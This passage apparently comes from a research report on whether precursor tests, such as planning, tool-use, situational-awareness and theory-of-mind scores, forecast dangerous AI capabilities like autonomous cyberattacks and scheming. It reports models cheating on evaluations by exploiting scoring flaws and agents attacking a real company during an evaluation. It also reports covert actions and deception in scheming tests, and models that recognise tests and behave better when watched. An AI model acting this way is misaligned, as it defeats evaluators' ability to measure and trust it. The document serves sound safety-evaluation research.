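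One alternative is to look at what each task requires. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds. For each of 15 models, they trained a program to predict from these ratings which questions the model would answer correctly. They scored the program by how often it ranked a question the model got right above one the model got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The weighted average score was 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks.

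A model's average score can't predict which questions the model will answer correctly, because it gives the same prediction for every question. Detailed information about skills helps to predict where an existing model will succeed. But Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor on each model's own results, so their study doesn't show that a skill measured today forecasts what a future model will do.

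### What a precursor adds

A precursor has *incremental validity* if it improves a prediction that already uses a general capability score. One way to measure this is the partial correlation between the precursor *P* and the target *T*, after removing the part of each that general capability *G* predicts:

*r*(*PT*·*G*) = (*r*_PT − *r*_PG × *r*_TG) / √((1 − *r*_PG²)(1 − *r*_TG²))

Suppose planning scores and attack scores correlate with general capability at 0.9 and 0.8, and with each other at 0.72. Because 0.9 × 0.8 is also 0.72, the partial correlation between planning and attack scores, controlling for general capability, is zero. Despite the strong correlation between the two, planning scores add nothing to a prediction of attack scores from general capability. If planning and attack scores instead correlated at 0.80, the partial correlation would be 0.31, and adding planning scores would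 raise the explained share of the variation in attack scores from 64% to about 67%.

We would expect the first result if general capability drives both scores and nothing else connects them. The order in which the scores rise would then depend only on how difficult the tests are. If the planning test had difficulty 2.0 and the attack test 2.5, Ho and colleagues' equation implies that the best models, improving by 0.55 units a year, would reach 50% on planning about eleven months before they reached 50% on attacks. A history quiz of difficulty 2.0 would give the same eleven months, and so would the index itself, so this lead would not make planning an especially useful precursor. If the difficulties were swapped, planning would arrive eleven months after the attack capability. The two tests would still rank the models in the same order, so a high correlation is no evidence that the precursor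 comes first.

A zero partial correlation doesn't show that the skill is unnecessary for the target ability. Attacks may well require planning, but if planning improves in step with other abilities, a developer can get the same warning from the general score. A positive partial correlation can also mislead, because any index measures general capability with some error. A planning score may seem to add information only because it is a second imperfect measure of general capability.

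The general score must also exclude the tests being studied. Pimpale and colleagues left out the target benchmark when calculating the principal component for their backtests, and Ruan and colleagues removed a mathematics test before predicting arithmetic. Epoch's published index includes many benchmarks that could serve as precursors or targets, so researchers would need to recalculate it without them.

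With 20 independent models, a partial correlation of 0.31 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.17 to 0.67, which is compatible with no added value. Ruling out zero would take about 43 models, and more in practice, because models from the same family are not independent. Few dangerous-capability tests have results for that many models.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes separate sets of predictors for biological and cyber risks, which makes sense only if specialised scores add information to general ones. The most relevant recent experiment, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), tests whether the way a model solves easy tasks predicts its ability on hard ones. The researchers kept only tasks that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved, and only the new models' correct solutions, so scores could not distinguish the new models.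 Another language model then compared these solutions in pairs with those of older models whose ability on the hard tasks was known.

Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, these comparisons cut the squared prediction error to about a fifth of the baseline's. The baseline was easy to beat because it assumed that every new model was as capable as the average model of the previous half-year. Still, the solutions to easy tasks helped predict performance on harder ones, including in cybersecurity. Hiding the models' use of tools roughly quadrupled the error in cybersecurity, from 0.20 to 0.79, but made no difference in coding.

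The method was less reliable over longer periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten tests, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025. The cybersecurity tests begin only in late 2025, because too few earlier models had scores on those benchmarks. They don't cover the arrival of reasoning models, which also made the forecast based on Epoch's index inaccurate.

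## Did planning and tool-use scores foresee autonomous cyberattacks?

Cyberattack is the best test so far of whether precursor skills give warning, because testers have scored a series of models on both short hacking tasks and complete attacks. In an autonomous attack, a model works through a network to its goal with no human help after the first instruction. This takes planning over many steps, skill with software tools and the ability to recover from mistakes. Researchers usually measure these skills together, by estimating the length of the tasks a model can complete, and rarely score them separately.

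### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, produces the best-known version of this measure, the time horizon. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, and METR records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the time *t* that a person needs:

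*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* is the slope, which determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the task length multiplies the odds of success by *e*^(−*b*).

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two figures are enough to work out the slope. At 27 minutes the odds of success are four to one, so *b*(log₂ 289 − log₂ 27) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. The difference between the two logarithms is 3.42, so *b* is about 0.4, and the odds of success fall by a third each time the task length doubles. The curve then gives these chances of success:

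| Time a skilled person needs | Claude Opus 4.5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 20 hours | 30% |

A 50% horizon of almost five hours doesn't mean that the model is reliable on tasks up to that length, since its 80% horizon is less than a tenth as long. Which horizon matters depends on the danger. The 80% horizon may be too strict a standard for misuse, because an attacker can try more than once. Three independent attempts with a 30% chance each give about a 66% chance of at least one success. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take humans, and the model may take much more or much less time.

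A time horizon can rise because the model plans better, uses tools better or knows more about software, and the measure doesn't show which. Performance on METR's software tasks is still a reasonable candidate for a precursor to cyberattack capability, whereas a time horizon for hacking tasks measures something closer to an easier version of the attack itself.

### A trend that the next models broke

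The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has calculated a horizon of this second kind since 2025, and its successive estimates can be used to test forecasts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, describes the method. Each task asks a model to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports the 80% horizon and allows each model 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

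In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is 2.8-fold growth per year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, which is 5.9-fold growth per year. AISI then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both models performed well above either trend. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

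AISI had checked how far the February estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That narrow range measures only how consistent the past models were with each other, so it couldn't show whether the forecast would hold for the next two models, which were not in the data.

AISI presents the fitted curve as a description of past results, not a prediction. Anyone planning safeguards would still have been tempted to extend it, and doing so would have led them to expect Mythos Preview's capabilities later than they arrived.

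### From short tasks to a complete attack

Hacking tasks test skills in isolation, but a real attack chains many together. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model attempts an attack from start to finish. In one range, "The Last Ones", the model attempts a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

Models solved short hacking tasks before they could complete a full attack on a cyber range. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved 73% of them and became the first model to complete the range "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. Treating the first success on an expert challenge as a warning would have given about twelve months' notice of the first complete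 attack on this range.

That is a respectable lead time, but nobody chose in advance which score should trigger an alarm. A developer who had waited for a score of 70% on the expert challenges would have had almost no warning. The lead may also reflect only a difference in difficulty, as the previous section explained, since a single challenge is easier than a chain of 32 steps.

Partial progress on the range itself gave a later but more specific signal. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 30% of its attempts. The average number of steps would therefore have shown models getting closer to a full attack while the completion rate was still zero.

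METR's software horizon would have been harder to use. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 implies a 30% chance of success on a 20-hour task, yet the model never finished "The Last Ones". AISI gave it only five attempts at the full computing budget, and a model with a 30% chance would fail all five about one time in six. The result is therefore consistent with the curve, but also with software skill being a poor predictor of the ability to carry out attacks.

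After the first report, AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview from partway through its development. This version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. The earlier version had been unable to complete "Cooling Tower". With so few attempts, the improvement on "The Last Ones" could easily be chance, but the first completions of "Cooling Tower" are harder to attribute to chance. AISI concludes that notable jumps in capability don't always require a new model release. A developer that tests only finished models could therefore miss one.

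GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete it, and that AISI took this as evidence that the gains were not confined to one company's models.

### Zero Energy

With both ranges solved, AISI needed harder ones. It spent five months building "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's security. Zero Energy had stronger defences than earlier ranges and, unlike them, no route that the designers had planted for the model to find. The models received a goal but no hints about how to reach it.

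AISI explicitly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve this range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Such explicit predictions are rare in this field. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 78%, but the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is still stark.

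The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The models solved the range the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had been out for about three months by then, so AISI's hardest test confirmed a capability that already existed but gave no warning of it. This will often happen with a range that takes five months to build if models improve noticeably every few months.

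A misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. AISI describes the starting point as one of "assumed compromise" in a statement quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The prediction concerned a harder range than the one the models solved, so the result doesn't strictly refute it. A correctly configured range might have gone unsolved for longer. The comparison between models is less affected, as long as GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage. AISI plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network, which should show how much the mistake helped.

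Other conditions also made the task easier than a real attack:

- The models ran without the safeguards against cyber misuse that the public versions have. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).
- The network had automated protection, but no security staff watched it or responded to the attack.
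- The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services on which most organisations rely, and its software updates dated from before September 2026.

Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine). But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Many real networks are less secure than the simulated one. AISI calls its results a floor, since better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guiding it could improve them.

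Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the systems they faced, designed experiments to test those hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on earlier ranges. Those ranges had a planted route that a model could complete without original research, so a list of precursor skills based on them would probably have left out research ability. That may have been the deciding skill on a network with no known route.

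### Which scores moved first

AISI's range shows a jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra but can't show what changed beforehand. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, ran the same two models through three sets of tests in September 2026. One set, the Atomic Challenges, consists of short, well-defined tasks in three areas. CyScenarioBench covers complete operations, including planning, adaptation and recovery from failures along the way. FrontierCyber sets goals on real software and devices in which nobody has planted a flaw. The scores below come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, with FrontierCyber's counts of 34 and 86 solved challenges out of 226 converted to percentages:

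| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: simulated network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 15% | 38% |

Two of the component skills developed before the ability to complete whole operations: GPT-5.6 Sol scored near the ceiling on both but low on complete operations. A warning threshold of 80% on either skill would have been reached no later than GPT-5.6 Sol, one model before the jump. But a score of 94% had little room to rise, so it was of little use for predicting what came next. A model with these component skills could have scored anywhere from 27% to 59% on complete operations. One likely reason is that small gains in the reliability of each step add up over a long chain.

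By contrast, the score on CyScenarioBench, the test in the table that comes closest to measuring planning, roughly doubled at the same time as the FrontierCyber score. This suggests that the ability to plan and recover rose together with the end-to-end capability, which is close to Barnett and Thiergart's scenario with no gap. But two models are too few to show a lead of a few months. To find one, Irregular would need the same scores for the models that came between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, including unfinished versions inside OpenAI.

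Evasion scores hardly changed while performance on complete operations improved sharply, so better evasion can't explain the improvement. But AISI's ranges have no human defenders, and "The Last Ones" didn't penalize models for setting off alerts, so a model could do well on them with mediocre evasion. In a real attack against a staffed security team, mediocre evasion might be the bottleneck.

FrontierCyber also shows that the difficulty of a realistic task is hard to judge in advance. Its designers estimate the difficulty of each challenge from features such as the strength of the defences, the number of steps an attack needs and how many people have already examined the system, according to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026). They sort the challenges into four bands. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of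 the Hard ones, so for that model these three labels had no visible connection with difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any Elite challenge, so the top band does seem to be harder than the others. Errors in difficulty estimates affect any indicator that depends on knowing which tasks are hard, including every forecast of a threshold.

### A by-product of general progress

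AISI leans towards the view that cyberattack capabilities are increasingly a by-product of progress in areas such as autonomy and programming, and less something developers train for (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). If so, a general capability score might have given the same warning about these models as any specialised test.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80% time horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. Models from two companies also reached a similar level of cyber skill within weeks of each other. But any two quickly rising series will look alike, whatever the cause, and AISI can't directly observe how the models it tests were trained, because other organisations trained them. Settling the question would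 require calculating the partial correlation described in the previous section across many more models than have completed a cyber range.

Even so, the by-product explanation means that developers can't assume a model is unable to hack just because they never trained it to. It also makes METR's software horizon more useful as an early sign, because companies constantly measure software skill for commercial reasons. But the sign isn't specific to hacking, since the same rise would be expected before advances in many harmless kinds of work.

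### Tests that run out and models that cheat

The time horizon is now least informative about the most dangerous models, because AISI's cyber suite contains only six tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit.

The logistic curve needs failures as well as successes. If a model passes everything, every increase in *h* makes the curve fit slightly better, so the estimate has no upper bound. AISI kept its token limit and used simple software around the models partly to avoid this. Without the limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a horizon. Its published figures for the newest models therefore understate what those models can do, which AISI accepts so that it can compare them with older ones. METR has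 run into the same difficulty, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Cheating is another source of error. A model cheats when it gets credit for a task without doing what the task was meant to test, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR published three values for the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol instead of one, and did not regard them as robust.

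An invented example shows how far apart such values can be. Suppose a model attempts an eight-hour task ten times, succeeds honestly four times, cheats three times and fails three times. With the slope of 0.4 calculated for Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon depends on what the evaluator does with the three cheating runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
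| Count it as failure | 40% | 4 hours |
| Leave it out | 57% | 13 hours |
| Count it as success | 70% | 34 hours |

The highest estimate is more than eight times the lowest, a difference of about three doublings. At AISI's February rate, that is over a year of progress. The range is this wide because the slope is shallow, so a modest change in the success rate corresponds to a very large change in task length.

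None of the three treatments is clearly correct for hacking. Unlike cheating on a mathematics test, breaking into the scoring program of a hacking test demonstrates some of the skill being tested, so an evaluator who discards the run discards evidence of that skill. Agents in an OpenAI evaluation went as far as attacking a real company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Counting all cheating as success overstates a model's ability, because some cheating requires no skill beyond reading a file that the evaluators forgot to hide.

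Familiar tasks can inflate scores even when a model doesn't cheat. Many hacking tests use publicly documented flaws, so a model may be repeating what it read in training. FrontierCyber avoids this by using real systems with no planted flaws, but this makes the difficulty of its tasks uncertain. Its scores also go out of date, since a flaw that was secret one week may be public the next. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same dated snapshot of the challenges.

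### Direction without a date

Every series showed models quickly getting better at hacking. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, applied METR's method to offensive cyber tasks with the help of ten security professionals. It found that capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. A government would have been right to strengthen its defences on the basis of any of these estimates. This is only a modest success for the indicators, because few people expected hacking to be an exception to the general improvement in newer models.

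The forecast dates were always too late. The Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro reports in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* that AISI revised its forecasts upwards throughout 2026 and progress still outran them. A simple calculation shows that the same data can support very different dates, so an unlucky pair of models isn't the only reason for the errors.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, and AISI put its 80% horizon at 16 minutes. A forecaster using that score to predict when a model would complete a 20-hour attack such as "The Last Ones" would have calculated that 6.2 more doublings were needed. To predict the first occasional successes rather than reliable ones, the forecaster would have needed the 30% horizon. With METR's slope of 0.4, that was already about 12 hours, less than one doubling short of 20 hours.

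| Success rate required | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | November 2029 | March 2028 |
| 30% | March 2026 | January 2026 |

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded in 30% of its attempts. The forecast of March 2026 was therefore very close, but a forecaster would have had no good reason to prefer it to the other three. The forecast combines the slower of AISI's two trends, which AISI had abandoned by February, with a slope taken from software tasks. It also treats a 32-step range as if it were one long task from the short-task suite. Choosing a different success rate moves the forecast date by more than two years, even at the faster rate of progress. AISI is right to warn that its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

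A shorter and simpler forecast has done somewhat better. AISI found that two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. On this basis, Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. The leading indicator here is the closed model's own result on a hacking test, so it can only help predict how soon an existing capability will spread beyond the developer's control. The gap may also change, and AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

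## Did situational-awareness tests foresee scheming?

Scheming is harder to catch early than hacking, because a model that schemes well would hide it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares such a model to a stock trader who breaks the law and hides the evidence. To an outsider, the trader looks as law-abiding as an honest colleague, and more successful. Testers therefore want to measure the skills that scheming requires before a model is skilled enough to hide its scheming.

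Situational awareness is one candidate precursor to scheming, because a model can't hide from oversight unless it knows that it is an AI system that people train and monitor. Another is theory of mind, the ability to reason about other minds. To deceive people, a model has to keep track of what they know and what they would do if they knew more. Both are "but for" skills in Pistillo and Stix's taxonomy, but neither gives a model a reason to deceive anyone.

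So far, researchers can compare these skills only with scheming seen in controlled tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research tested for covert actions, which OpenAI defines as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information", and found them in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the models then in use could suddenly start scheming in significantly harmful ways.

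### How testers measure the two skills

Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024. It covers seven components of situational awareness, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). In one of them, a model reads short excerpts of text and decides whether each comes from a test or from real use. A scheming model would also have to notice its situation without a prompt, in the middle of other work, and act on what it noticed. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests that cover stealth as well as situational awareness.

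Apollo Research built tests of this more active kind in May 2024. In each one, the model has software tools and a task that it can finish only by reasoning about itself or about someone else's knowledge. One self-reasoning task, which Google DeepMind designed, asks for an email containing a mild swearword. A filter garbles the word, so the model has to notice that something is changing its own output. In a theory-of-mind task, the model orders supplies for a party at which parents will learn their baby's sex. It has to read the doctor's result without letting the user find out. Each task has three levels of difficulty, which differ only in how much help the model gets:

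| Level | Swearword task | Party task |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The prompt explains the filter and says where to find the list of forbidden words | The prompt tells the model to mention nothing and to delete anything that gives the result away |
| Medium | The prompt suggests trying out the phrase first and looking for clues | The prompt gives the model full authority to keep the result from the user |
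| Hard | No hint | The prompt asks only that the result be a surprise |

Apollo used these tests to assess GPT-4o for the system card, OpenAI's report on the model's safety. In December 2024, Apollo released tests of scheming itself. These give a model a goal and let it discover that the goal conflicts with what its developers or users want, then record whether it deceives or undermines them. They also come in three levels. In one test, the easy version tells the model to check for a conflict and suggests what to do about it, the medium version only raises the question, and the hard version does neither.

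### Apollo's comparison of precursor and target

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) is the most direct comparison of precursor and target scores for scheming. Apollo ran both sets of tests on 22 models, 100 times per test for each model, and checked whether the precursor scores had predicted the target scores.

The study first checked whether the harder versions of its tests were in fact harder. Moving from the easy to the medium version lowered the success rate in 75.9% of comparisons for the precursor tests and raised it in 8.3%, compared with 55.3% and 7.9% for the scheming tests. Moving from medium to hard produced many more ties, because many models scored zero on both versions. Ties at zero don't show which model is closer to succeeding.

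Apollo then compared both sets of test scores with a general capability score from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The correlation was 0.816 for the precursor tests and 0.412 for the scheming tests. Only the first was statistically significant, although the second was just below the 0.42 needed with 22 models. The 95% confidence interval for the scheming correlation runs from about −0.01 to 0.71, so scheming scores could be unrelated to general capability or quite strongly linked to it.

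If general capability were the only link between precursor and scheming scores, the correlation between them would be the product of these two figures, 0.816 × 0.412, or about 0.34. The precursors would then explain about 11% of the variation in scheming scores (the square of the correlation). They would have to explain clearly more than that to be worth running alongside an ordinary benchmark.

Apollo found that precursor scores explained little of the variation in scheming scores. Precursor scores predicted scheming scores better on the easy tests than at the other two difficulty levels. Even the predictions on easy tests relied on hindsight, because nobody in 2024 could have known which part of the later scheming tests would be most predictable.

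Twenty-two models are also too few to detect a moderate contribution from the precursors. Even if the precursors had explained 25% of the variation in scheming scores, more than twice the baseline, their partial correlation would have been about 0.31, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

### Looking for an alarm level

A developer doesn't need a strong correlation if models always reach a certain precursor score before they do well on scheming tests. Apollo looked for such a score by trying ten thresholds for the precursor score against ten for the scheming score, at each level of difficulty. For each pair, a model counted as a miss if it scored below the precursor threshold but above the scheming threshold.

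Some pairs of thresholds had few misses, but often for a trivial reason. One pair set the precursor threshold at 0.32 and the scheming threshold at 0.85. Almost any warning system would pass that test, and a developer would want to hear about scheming long before a model did it in 85% of attempts. The useful pairs set the precursor threshold at least as high as the scheming threshold. If the precursor is easier, a model should reach 0.4 on it before reaching 0.4 on scheming. Many of these pairs produced misses. Apollo also recorded false alarms, which it considers less serious than misses, and judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

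The search used the same 22 models to compare 300 pairs and to count their errors. Some pairs are likely to look good by luck, so the true error rates of the best ones are probably higher than they appear.

Apollo also tested whether models scored higher on the precursor tests than on scheming tests of the same difficulty, as they should if the precursor skills develop first. They mostly did at the easy and medium levels, but not at the hard level. Apollo calls this a test of temporal ordering, but it compares success rates rather than dates, so it shows which tests are easier but not how long before scheming the precursor skills appear.

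### Why the hard tests misled

Apollo thinks its hard precursor tests were badly designed because many of them depend on a single unexpected insight. In the swearword task without hints, the model has to suspect that something is altering its output. Outputs are almost never altered in normal use, so even very capable models don't check for it and score zero.

That mistake is dangerous in a warning system because a developer who saw a score of zero might conclude that the model was poor at reasoning about itself, when it had only failed to guess one fact about an odd situation. Removing hints makes a test harder, but the added difficulty may be unrelated to the skill being tested. Apollo concludes that the easy versions were somewhat useful predictors, while the hard versions were neutral or actively misleading.

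The scheming tests had a different problem because they measured a mixture of ability and inclination. Suppose a strong model would succeed in 90% of its attempts to scheme but tries in only 10% of tests, while a weaker model would succeed in 30% of its attempts and tries in 60% of tests. The strong model scores 9% and the weaker model 18%, so a perfect test of ability would predict the wrong order of scheming scores. This mixture may also be why general capability correlated much less with the scheming scores than with the precursor scores. Apollo doubts that testers can fully separate ability from inclination for scheming, though it thinks the distinction still holds for other dangers, such as automated AI research.

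The misses may therefore show only that the tests failed to detect self-reasoning or theory of mind in models that had them, so they don't prove that scheming is possible without these skills. Which explanation is right hardly matters to a developer choosing an early indicator, because even a skill that scheming requires gives no warning if the tests can't measure it properly.

Apollo presents the work as a research note, less rigorous than a published paper, and cautions that other precursor tests might do better. It still calls the reliability it found "clearly insufficient" for high-stakes use. It mainly advises trying to build a test of the target capability before a test of a precursor, though a direct test isn't always possible with current models.

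The advice is sensible within limits. A direct test avoids the uncertain inference from a precursor skill to the target capability, and an easier version of the test can still give some early warning, as partial progress on AISI's cyber ranges did. But direct testing gives up much of the lead time that made precursors attractive. A direct test of scheming also depends on the model behaving in the test as it would elsewhere, which becomes less likely as situational awareness improves.

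### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is the part of situational awareness that lets a model tell a test from real use. Researchers measure it in three ways.

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine models and 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a score of 0.83, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. On transcripts of agents using tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.95, and the human reviewers were almost perfect. The models also classed more transcripts as tests than there actually were.

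Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models, 746 newer transcripts and questions chosen separately for each model. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of three companies' families: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.89), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (0.87) and GPT-5.4 (0.83). The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being tested.

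Small differences between these scores mean little. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen for one model can lower another's score by up to 0.08, which is more than the gap between the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in their test. The mix of real-use transcripts can also change the ranking, because all the models rated conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini.

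A second method is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and count how often it mentions being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports a rate of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for an experimental model partway through a later kind of training. But Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Apollo in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs on some scheming tests. The rate depends on the test as well as the model, so a higher rate in a later report doesn't necessarily mean the skill has improved.

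Li and colleagues treat the stated rate as a lower bound, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They treat the answer to a direct question as an upper bound, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The upper bound holds only if the model answers honestly, and they note that nobody has tested this assumption.

The third method measures a model's internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In each layer, they found the direction along which activity differs between prompts that mention a real user and prompts that mention an evaluator. They then tested whether activity along that direction separated real conversations from benchmark questions. At each model's best layer, it did, with a score above 0.7.

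The same models almost never mentioned being tested. Another language model graded their answers to 1,000 questions from an honesty test and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The internal signal was at most weakly correlated with mentions of testing, never above 0.19. Heidari and colleagues made the models mention testing more often by strengthening the signal, so the two are related. But a developer who reads only a model's reasoning could miss most of what the network represents about its situation. The models were fairly small and the prompts simple, so the result may not carry over to the largest models.

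### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it normally would, though the evidence is mixed.

Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, reports that covert behaviour rises when researchers suppress a model's awareness of being tested and falls when they increase it. This makes falling scheming rates hard to interpret. For example, after OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI warned that models getting better at recognising tests may have affected the results.

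In the worst case, this effect could reverse a trend. Suppose a model acts covertly in 5% of runs when it recognises a test and in 20% when it does not. If it recognises one test in ten, its measured rate is 18.5%. Suppose its successor acts covertly twice as often in both situations but recognises eight tests in ten. The successor's measured rate is 16%, so the developer would see a small improvement even though the model had become twice as prone to covert action. Situational awareness would still have risen before the danger, but it would also have distorted the measurement meant to confirm that danger.

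Other studies find much weaker effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates more than one percentage point higher in one setting than in the other. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that awareness stated in a model's reasoning had a limited effect on its behavior.

The newest models may be changing faster than these studies. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post from November (peralice, 2026), describes a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour reduced the rate of shortcuts by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming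 task that happened to have exploitable flaws, so its good record on obvious traps may not extend to real work. The author spent only a couple of days on the experiment, calls it very tentative and changed the post's title after a reader objected.

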